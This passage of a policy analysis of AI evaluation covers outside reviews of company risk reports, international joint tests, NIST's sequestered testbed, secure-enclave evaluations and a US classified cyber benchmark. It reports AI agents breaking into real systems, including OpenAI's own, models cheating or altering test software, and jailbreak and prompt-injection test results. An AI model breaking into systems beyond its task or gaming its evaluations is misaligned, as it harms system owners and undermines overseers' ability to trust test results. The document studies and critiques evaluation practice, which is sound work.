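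METR's published conclusions don't look very lenient, though. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR criticised the August report in October, while Anthropic held a veto, and again in November. Anthropic responded to the first review by giving METR more access, or at least wasn't deterred by it. However, a veto makes this record hard to interpret, because readers may never learn of a review that a company blocked.

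Outside review can also help before the review is written. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth case of Claude breaking into a real system. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

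The bigger weakness in these cases is the company's control over the questions, because an investigator can answer them all honestly and still leave the public without the facts it most needs. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

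Companies and evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing on scope and redaction rules before an incident, when neither side knows what an inquiry would find. A government institute could also read the full version of a redacted review and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the review's conclusions. UK AISI and CAISI already handle developers' secrets, so this would expose little beyond what companies already trust governments to protect.

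## Joint tests by the international network of institutes

Government institutes can also check one another's work by running the same test. In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

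At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the institutes renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The name fits the network's joint exercises, which were mainly about how to test models and only secondarily about how safe the models were.

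| Exercise | Led by | Models | Material | Who ran the models | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | The three leaders (US only for the 14 languages) | Not given |
| Multilingual, early 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of 10 languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each | 1 |
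| Agents: leaks and fraud, mid-2025 | Singapore | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of 9 languages | Singapore | 1 |
| Agents: cybersecurity, mid-2025 | UK | Two open-weight models, unnamed | 119 hacking challenges | UK, EU, Australia | 10 per task |

The reports on the 2025 exercises do not list the United States as a participant. The network's account of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul mentions no further joint test.

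The pilot is the clearest check on reproducibility because three institutes separately ran the same benchmarks on the same model. In the 2025 exercises, the institutes mostly divided the work, so those exercises are more informative about translation, faulty tools and marking.

### Differences in settings

On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, Singapore first scored Llama at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%. The margins of error on the British and American scores were only about half a point. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US had used the same examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams exchanged code and logs, read transcripts together, and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from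 the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. A correct answer can count as wrong if the software doesn't recognise its format, or if the model reaches the limit before giving it. After the fix, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points to 96.2%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The model scored 73.3 with the UK's prompt, which gave basic instructions and no examples. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's, which added four examples, and 82.7 with the US's, which gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. These are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is in the reference answer) and recall (how much of the reference answer the model gave). If the model gives a correct two-word answer plus two extra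 words, precision is 50%, recall is 100%, and F1 is 67%. Some of the US lead may therefore come from instructions that produced answers with fewer extra words. The US changed several things at once, so the pilot can't separate their effects.

The cybersecurity tests of 2025 changed one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped, although one model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. That model had got stuck repeating nearly the same reasoning in over half of its runs. UK AISI later found that newer models benefit from large token budgets, so evaluators can't reuse one generation's limit for the next.

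Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, affected only one of the two models. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, that model tried more varied actions, but its average score on InterCode, the easier set of challenges, fell by about 39%. The other model had extra settings that ruled out unlikely words, which may explain why temperature didn't affect it. The report's closing summary mixes up the two models. South Korea separately varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in the leak and fraud tasks, with five runs at each setting, and found no significant effect on how safely another model behaved.

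### Translation

For the multilingual exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks.

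Japan translated one of the datasets into ten languages and also compared jailbreaks in Japanese and English. They worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and on the other 33% and 23% of the time. South Korea examined 127 jailbreak prompts whose answers differed in content between Korean and English. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29. The split should have been roughly even if language made no difference, so this is good evidence that protection is weaker in Korean.

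A literal translation can still change what a prompt tests. Canada's reviewer judged Cantonese answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The reviewer found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described an offence, because the Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. One model also answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. In Farsi, Canada found that refusals were often indirect, and the automatic marker missed them unless they came at the start.

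Translating tasks for agents was harder because the institutes also had to translate parts of the tools, about 1,000 in all. If a task contains a name in Telugu script and the agent converts it to English letters, a tool that searches for an exact match will find nothing. Canada's team recorded technical failures in about 14% of one agent's Telugu tasks on sensitive information, compared with 1.3% in English.

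### Failures that look like safety

The leak and fraud exercise had three types of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent had to refuse. In others, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, which the agent had to ignore. The rest were harmless requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password, and the agent had to handle them safely. The two agents passed an average of about 46% and 23% of tasks across the languages.

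An incompetent agent can pass some of these tasks by accident. The weaker agent did 8 points better in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. Canada's team concluded that the agents were no more careful in Farsi, just worse at using the tools needed to carry out an attack. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. In harmless tasks, the same incompetence counts as a failure, so a pass rate that combines both kinds of task is a poor measure of either safety or ability.

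Faulty test environments also lowered scores in the cybersecurity exercise. In one challenge, the agent was instructed to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another challenge in all ten attempts. In at least one of these, the test computer couldn't download a file that staff could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A keyword like "timeout" will produce some false alarms, and a better model might have worked around the faults.

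### People and automatic markers

In the multilingual exercise, the language model used as a judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. They disagreed most often when an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful advice, and the judge accepted it.

The judge's overall rate of agreement with reviewers can hide how many unacceptable answers it misses. On one dataset, Japanese reviewers found 111 unacceptable answers among 800, and the judge caught 52 of them. It still agreed with the reviewers about acceptability 93% of the time, because most answers were acceptable and it never rejected an acceptable one. A report based on the judge alone would have put the rate of unacceptable answers at 6.5% instead of 13.9%.

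Disagreement was higher for agents, ranging from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for another, depending on the language. Japan's percentages for the safer agent in English work out as follows:

| Type of task | Tasks | Passed by people | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, malicious instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request, hidden risk | 25 | 17 | 17 |
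| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The totals are identical, but the judge was much too lenient about harmful requests and much too strict about malicious instructions. An evaluator who compared only the totals would have seen no error. France's team recommended reporting each type of task separately, and these figures strongly support this.

The human marks are not fully reliable either. On the weaker agent's 25 harmless English tasks, Japan reports seven passes (28%) and Australia three (12%). Singapore ran each task only once, so the two teams probably interpreted the same transcripts differently. Australia attributed most of the failures to tools that didn't finish running, and it's unclear how such cases should be marked for safety. On the other types of task, the two countries' English figures differ by at most one task.

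Japan's team also noted that reviewers in the multilingual exercise could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had marked it. For the agent exercise, Singapore kept the judges' marks off the main marking sheet. This improvement may explain some of the increase in disagreement, since the judges' marks were less likely to sway reviewers.

### From the exercises to agreed practices

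In February 2026, the network published eight points of consensus from the San Diego meeting. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should:

- define their objectives in advance
- report enough detail for others to repeat the test
- match elicitation to the purpose of the test
- check quality, for instance by reading transcripts
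- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- include uncertainty estimates and design for real-world conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

The exercises directly support the points about detail, quality checks and languages. The points about separate descriptions and plain language are sensible but rest on judgement, because no exercise tested whether they lead to better decisions. The ten members' agreement is also not fully independent. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST stated that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guidance on benchmarks.

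The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a fuller practice document in July, around the time of its Seoul meeting. It builds on NIST AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. The first steps, defining what to measure and choosing benchmarks, largely follow NIST's draft. Evaluators then design a protocol. They should mark every model's answers the same way, but may vary the prompts to find each model's best performance. The pilot supports this distinction. The GSM8K scores differed partly because of inconsistent marking, which was a mistake, while the SQuAD2.0 scores differed because of prompts, a legitimate choice that the teams needed to report.

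For elicitation experiments, the network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions, adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the full set, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The network acknowledges that these percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they can leave a small benchmark with too few questions for a precise score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might have only 50 left for the final score. A result of 75% would then have a 95% interval from about 63% to 87%, twice as wide as if all 200 had counted. An evaluator with 1,000 questions could adjust the prompts on 150 and keep nearly all the rest for the final score.

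The advice on code is ordinary software engineering, such as building the test from interchangeable parts. No exercise compared teams that followed it with teams that didn't. The advice on running the test is to start with small trial runs and keep full logs of both the tested model and the automatic marker. The pilot supports keeping logs, since the teams used them to find out why their GSM8K scores differed.

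Debugging continues throughout the test. Evaluators read transcripts, especially of failures, and compare early results with published scores, in case a hosting company is running a degraded version of the model. The misnamed file shows why they read failures. The evidence is strongest for checking automatic markers against human markers on a representative sample, and Japan's results suggest that evaluators should do this separately for each type of task. The network also recommends several attempts at each question but doesn't say how many. In the cybersecurity exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five is a reasonable starting point for similar tests.

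### Exclusions and open questions

The practice document does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, agents, expert-level abilities and a model's tendencies, as well as uplift studies and open-ended real-world tests. The network's 2025 exercises were about safeguards and agents, so the document does not cover much of what the members learned from them. The members plan to give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

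The members have not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or how flexible report templates should be. They also don't know how to measure evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express in writing. For evaluators with little money, it's unclear which practices matter most and whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough. France's institute suggests starting with light tests and asking which results would change a decision. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole applications as well as the models inside them, because people use the applications.

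In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold jailbreaks and dangerous biological or cyber material. The pilot suggests that a description of the method won't always be enough for another team to reproduce the result. Singapore and the United States had run GSM8K tests with almost identical descriptions, and they found out why their scores differed only by exchanging code and logs. They could do this easily because the model was open-weight and the questions were public.

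## Testing when neither side may see the other's data

In many tests, the developer won't hand over the model's weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to send its private questions to the developer's computers. They can give the weights and the questions to a third party they both trust, or put them into a computer that neither side can look inside.

### NIST's sequestered testbed

NIST (2026) announced its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July, which its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs separately from CAISI. An organisation with unpublished data, such as a genetics laboratory, supplies a dataset and a task, and a developer supplies a model. NIST then tests the model on the data in a closed environment, so that the developer never sees the questions and the data's owner never receives the model.

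NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tests, all of which use images. In the quantum science test, a model looks at 641 measurements of quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons, and estimates the probability that each image shows no dot, one dot or two. In the genomics test, which has 10,000 items, the model judges whether a set of genetic variants has the right labels. In the public safety test, which has 3,000 items, it judges whether three frames from a video show an emergency.

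A developer enters by signing a participation agreement, adapting its model to NIST's interface and joining a first-come queue. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified government material. The developer gets one score for each test, with a 95% interval, and can compare it with other models' scores. NIST publishes the results of every submitted system under the submitter's name, so a developer can't withhold a bad result.

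All this depends on developers trusting NIST with their models, which is much harder for a company whose weights were expensive to produce than for the developer of an open-weight model. At launch, NIST had results from only one model, an open-source example that it didn't name. NIST (2026) eventually wants hundreds of tests and leading models from industry, but it isn't yet clear whether the leading companies will take part in AITE.

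### The face recognition precedent

NIST has run tests like this for years. The division behind AITE also includes the agency's biometrics group, and AITE's design closely follows NIST's face recognition tests, in which companies submit software and NIST runs it on photographs they never see. Under NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, a developer fits its software to a published interface, runs it through a validation package, encrypts the result, and sends NIST a download link. NIST reruns the software on the validation images to check that it gives the same output on NIST's computers before starting the real test.

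NIST does not allow software to learn from the test images or contact any server. If the software tries to contact one, NIST stops all of that developer's tests and deletes its reports. A developer may normally submit only once every four months. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, say this limit slows developers in tuning their software to the test data and saves NIST computing time.

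Under these terms, 296 developers had submitted 814 algorithms for checking whether two photographs show the same person by 2022, according to Biometric Update. The arrangement also lets NIST use pictures that nobody could publish, such as police mugshots, visa photographs and images of child abuse, which developers could not legally hold. For a 2019 report, NIST ran nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images. It found that the accuracy of most of the algorithms varied between demographic groups, which most of the companies would have struggled to discover from their own data.

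The precedent is weaker for large AI models. Face recognition software is compact, and its output is a number that a computer can compare with the right answer. AITE's first tests are similar because the answers are probabilities or a yes or no. But a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice produces pages of text that somebody has to read and mark.

### How much a score gives away

The four-month limit makes sense because every score tells the developer something about the hidden test. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, each marked right or wrong. The total score can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so it reveals at most

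log₂(1,001) ≈ 10 bits

If the evaluator returns a mark for every item, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results, and one submission can reveal up to 1,000 bits.

In the worst case, the items are yes-or-no questions and the developer submits a program that always answers "yes". The marks for each item then reveal the whole answer key after one submission. If the developer received only total scores, it would need at least 101 submissions to learn the key, because the key contains 1,000 bits and each score can reveal at most slightly less than 10. In practice it would need more, because most scores are fairly predictable and so reveal less than the maximum. The evaluator should also shuffle the items each time, or a later program could output a stored copy of the key without solving any of the questions.

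If K is the number of possible results and the evaluator is willing to leak B bits over the life of the benchmark, the number of submissions N from one developer should satisfy

N ≤ B / log₂(K)

The table uses an arbitrary limit of 100 bits, a tenth of the answer key, to show the trade-off between frequent submissions and detailed feedback.

| Feedback on 1,000 items | Most bits per submission | Submissions allowed |
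|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 100 |
| Score to the nearest 5 percentage points | 4.4 | 22 |
| Score to the nearest percentage point | 6.7 | 15 |
| Exact total | 10 | 10 |
| Exact totals for ten topics of 100 items each | 67 | 1 |
| A mark for every item | 1,000 | 0 |

A developer who receives exact totals would take more than three years to use up its ten submissions at one every four months, but only ten weeks at one a week.

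Rounding a score removes little useful information if it is no coarser than the score's uncertainty. A model that scores 70% on 1,000 items has a 95% interval of nearly 3 points either side, so the tenths of a point are almost no use for judging its ability. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the example model's error rate on the genomics test as 0.5606, with an interval of 0.5492 to 0.5721. Four decimal places allow 10,001 possible values, or about 13 bits. Rounding to two places would reduce that to under 7 bits without removing anything readers could use.

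Topic scores are more useful to a developer, but they leak far more about the test, especially when each topic has few items. To explain a model's mistakes, an evaluator could instead publish a small batch of items with their marks, then replace those items in the test.

A cap on submissions is still needed when bits are counted, because a developer can also benefit from luck. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that one leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. If 27 versions all had a true score of 70% on the 1,000 items, and their luck was independent, the best would score about 73% on average, compared with about 71% for the best of three. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

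The cap should cover a whole organisation and its affiliates, or a company could enter under several names. AITE's road map has a first-come queue but doesn't mention a minimum gap between submissions. NIST should copy the four-month rule from its face recognition tests, unless the participation agreement already sets a minimum gap.

### Putting both secrets into protected hardware

None of these rules helps if the developer won't let the model leave its control. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. On 27 March 2026, CAISI announced a joint research agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that its owners won't share. They will study how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential,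 according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). CAISI wants to use the findings in voluntary standards, for instance on measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. By early December, NIST's list of the centre's news included no results from the agreement, so the evidence comes from OpenMined's work with others.

OpenMined's software, PySyft, can combine several privacy techniques. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs among them, which rely on mathematics instead of special hardware. The pilots with AI developers used secure enclaves. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. A test in an enclave goes like this:

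1. The developer or the evaluator rents a suitable computer and starts the enclave. Whoever does so can switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
2. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and check that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. If necessary, each side supplies a fake version of its secret, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
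4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code for the test.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides chose in advance. It then shuts down and its contents disappear.

The fingerprint in step 2 is a hash, a short number that changes if anybody alters the software. The enclave signs it with a private key that comes from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. But a matching hash shows only that two copies of the software are the same. To know what the software does, somebody has to read the source code, build it and check that it produces the same hash. Ideally anyone can do this, so the two sides don't have to rely on each other's checks.

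Step 5 is harder, because the code may itself contain trade secrets. OpenMined's solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, while a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list includes adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending a message over a network. The reviewer can't see how the developer has combined the operations, but knows that none of them can carry the questions out of the enclave.

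Both sides still have to trust the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not to collude. According to Trask and colleagues, the two would have to work together to break the protection. A security flaw could also break it, and researchers have found such flaws in earlier enclaves. Some leaked information through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes.

### From five rows to a commercial model

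OpenMined first tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the rehearsal in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used an old public model (GPT-2) and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the real secrets. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent almost all the remaining time preparing and approving the computation.

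*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first pilots to use real confidential data, which tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one test with prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. These prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

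The protection was less complete than designed. Google's engineers judged it too much work to rebuild the model's software from open-source parts, so some of the code in the enclave was proprietary. AVERI couldn't inspect all of this code, and the tool couldn't check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the operating system and get the same hash, because the builds use private signing keys.

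Google owned the model, rented out the computer and ran the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint. The argument about collusion is less reassuring when the cloud company is also the developer, which has the most to gain from seeing the questions. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, so Google couldn't simply switch off the encryption unnoticed, but the pilot's technical checks replaced only part of the evaluators' trust in Google. Running the test on a rival's cloud would be more convincing, and Google should be able to accept that if enclaves protect weights as well as their supporters believe.

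Nobody has yet shown that the method works for the largest models. The AVERI test ran on a single NVIDIA H100, a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so holding them would require at least 13 such processors. NVIDIA advertises protection for groups of up to eight newer processors, each with more memory, but Trask and colleagues still list clusters of many machines as future work. Larger clusters also create new side channels, because the timing of messages between processors might reveal how the developer built the model. The encryption itself slows the computation by less than 5%.

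The pilots also did not test agents. They sent prompts and collected responses, while a cyber agent needs tools, target computers and perhaps internet access, which an enclave is supposed to block. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer, because if a model altered its test software, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt. That seems optimistic, because by their own description the enclave measures each layer of software as it loads. They warn that an administrator with access could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash, and a capable agent might be able to do the same.

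### Bad questions and unread transcripts

Outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they can't see. The example model's results on AITE show why this matters. In the quantum test, the score is the average squared error of the three probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose the right answer is "one dot", or (0, 1, 0), and a program ignores the picture and gives each possibility a third. Its error is

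(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) / 3 ≈ 0.22

It can never do worse than that, yet the example model's error was 0.27, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.30. Its error rate on the genomics test averaged 56%, which was also worse than the 50% expected from coin flips.

The quantum result may mean that the model was confident and often wrong. The genomics result is stranger, because a model with no ability should do about as well as chance. The model might have consistently misread the instructions or the images, the test software might have parsed its answers incorrectly, or some of the labels might be wrong. Any geneticist could quickly check if the questions were public, but because they are sequestered, only NIST and the laboratory that supplied the data can.

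NIST has taken some precautions. A custom algorithm assigned the labels for the quantum test, and four experts independently inspected all of them (NIST, 2026). AITE could also borrow the face recognition tests' validation step, which catches faults in the set-up without revealing anything about the real images. To have the questions themselves checked, it could let a few experts from outside NIST inspect each dataset under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old items when it replaces them.

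Enclaves can create a worse problem if the two sides agree to release only a total score, because nobody could then see whether the model had refused to answer, run out of tokens or found a way to cheat. Evaluators have caught all three by reading transcripts. But the two sides can agree to release more than a score. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the model's responses themselves. This gave away nothing about the prompts, because only the evaluator received the responses. A developer would reasonably want to limit how much text leaves the enclave, in case the evaluator's code hides some of the weights in it.

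The developer loses more in that arrangement. When UK AISI and CAISI attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, the companies could study the attacks and repair the weaknesses. Google can't study responses it never sees, so if AVERI found a dangerous one, it would have to at least describe the prompt before Google could fix the problem. The two sides should agree in advance on how AVERI would disclose such a failure, perhaps by sharing new prompts that trigger it.

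Elicitation is also slower, because both sides have to approve every change to the code. At the pace of the 2024 rehearsal, 20 changes would take about nine hours of joint meetings. Evaluators can do some of this work on a fake model, but it won't have the real model's quirks.

Finally, the evaluator can't tell from the enclave's fingerprint whether the developer uploaded the model its customers use or a more cautious version. The evaluator can make a substitution harder to hide by including some harmless prompts in the test and sending the same ones to the public product. If the responses differ by more than the model's normal variation, the developer should explain why.

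## The classified American benchmark and the private auditors

The American government keeps the questions, method and pass mark of its newest cyber benchmark secret. NIST also hides the questions in its sequestered testbed, but it publishes its method and every result. President Trump ordered the cyber benchmark on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord under which the companies will hire private auditors. Government agencies test what a model can do, while the auditors are supposed to check whether a company's safety controls work.

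### What the order sets up

The order was a change of direction for an administration that had promised in 2025 to remove regulatory barriers to AI. According to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, one of the reasons was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws could also help attackers.

Section 3 of the White House order divides the work as follows:

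| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for access | Treasury; the Department of War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
| Designate a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War |
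| Select trusted partners for early access | Developers and the government together | Not specified |

NIST has a say in building the benchmark but is not among the agencies listed for designating models. The order doesn't mention CAISI, even though the centre has tested unreleased models.

The extent of the NSA's power is unclear. After a sentence about building the benchmark, setting the threshold and sharing results "as appropriate", the order continues: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The determination could be the threshold, the decision that a particular model exceeds it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to be both. Senator Ted Budd thinks the director also decides when to share results, according to a 2026 letter from his office.

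Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use apply to the government's access. The partners get the model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack. The order also tells CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate, so it treats these models as useful to defenders as well as dangerous.

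The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a window before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. The government could get the model on 30 January at the earliest, but 25 February would also be allowed, because the order sets a maximum and no minimum.

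An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Trump rejected that draft, and that White House adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying releases. CAISI finished its whole assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days, so 30 days is probably enough for a cyber benchmark if the developer provides a working model for the full period.

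### How voluntary is it?

The last clause of Section 3 rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that only half of the scheme is voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. He is right about the order, which lets the NSA designate a model without the developer's consent. In practice, though, the agency would have little to test before release unless the developer cooperated. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but it also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake can't use the order to challenge the designation in court.

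The clause against licensing also limits only Section 3. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that knows this may not feel free to refuse a nonbinding request.

For the public, the greater risk is that a developer refuses to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target. The agencies also have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

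### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

On 9 June, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

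The government has not published any such instruction. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the story.

Senator Budd's public letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, does not independently confirm the halt, because it cites the *Journal* as its source. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

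CAISI continued to publish assessments of Chinese models, two in July and one in September. The simplest explanation is that officials exempted foreign models from the instruction, though they may have relaxed it for other reasons. Some American cyber scores also became public, because the July report on GLM-5.2 included results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same hacking tests for comparison. But the public lost the prospect of a full report on an American model, including its safeguards and weaknesses.

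### A framework that outsiders can't read

The agencies' deadline for the benchmark and the voluntary framework was 1 August. They appear to have finished the framework around then but didn't publish it. The evidence that they are using it is indirect, such as the reported White House request in September that held up UK AISI's access to new models.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework and then sued. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. The first page shows little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. The file's name suggests this was a first batch of records from Kratsios's office, so other batches may contain more. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case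 expected to agree on a schedule for further releases soon.

The order excludes a licensing requirement, so its text doesn't support Marcus's description of the framework as a way of deciding which models companies can release. Officials could still be using the reviews to pressure companies informally, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the framework.

### How much needs to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks themselves. Publishing them would risk contamination, and a developer that wanted to avoid the label could train its model on them to score just below the threshold. A realistic test might also use a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or a method that American spies have seen a foreign government use. Publishing either would directly help attackers.

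These arguments apply much less to other facts about the benchmark. Suppose a model becomes covered if it solves at least 50 of 100 tasks. A model that solves 45% of such tasks on average would reach 50 by luck about 18% of the time. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 200, it would reach the threshold only about 2.5% of the time. The government could publish the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the margin of error without telling an attacker anything useful. Developers would then know how seriously to take a result close to the threshold.

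Faults in the test could cause the opposite mistake. If 20 of the 100 tasks were impossible because of missing files or broken tools, a model that could solve 60% of the working tasks would score 48 and avoid the label. Japan's AI Safety Institute caught a fault in its test of GLM-5.3 partly because it had other scores to compare with. Far fewer people can make such comparisons when a benchmark is classified.

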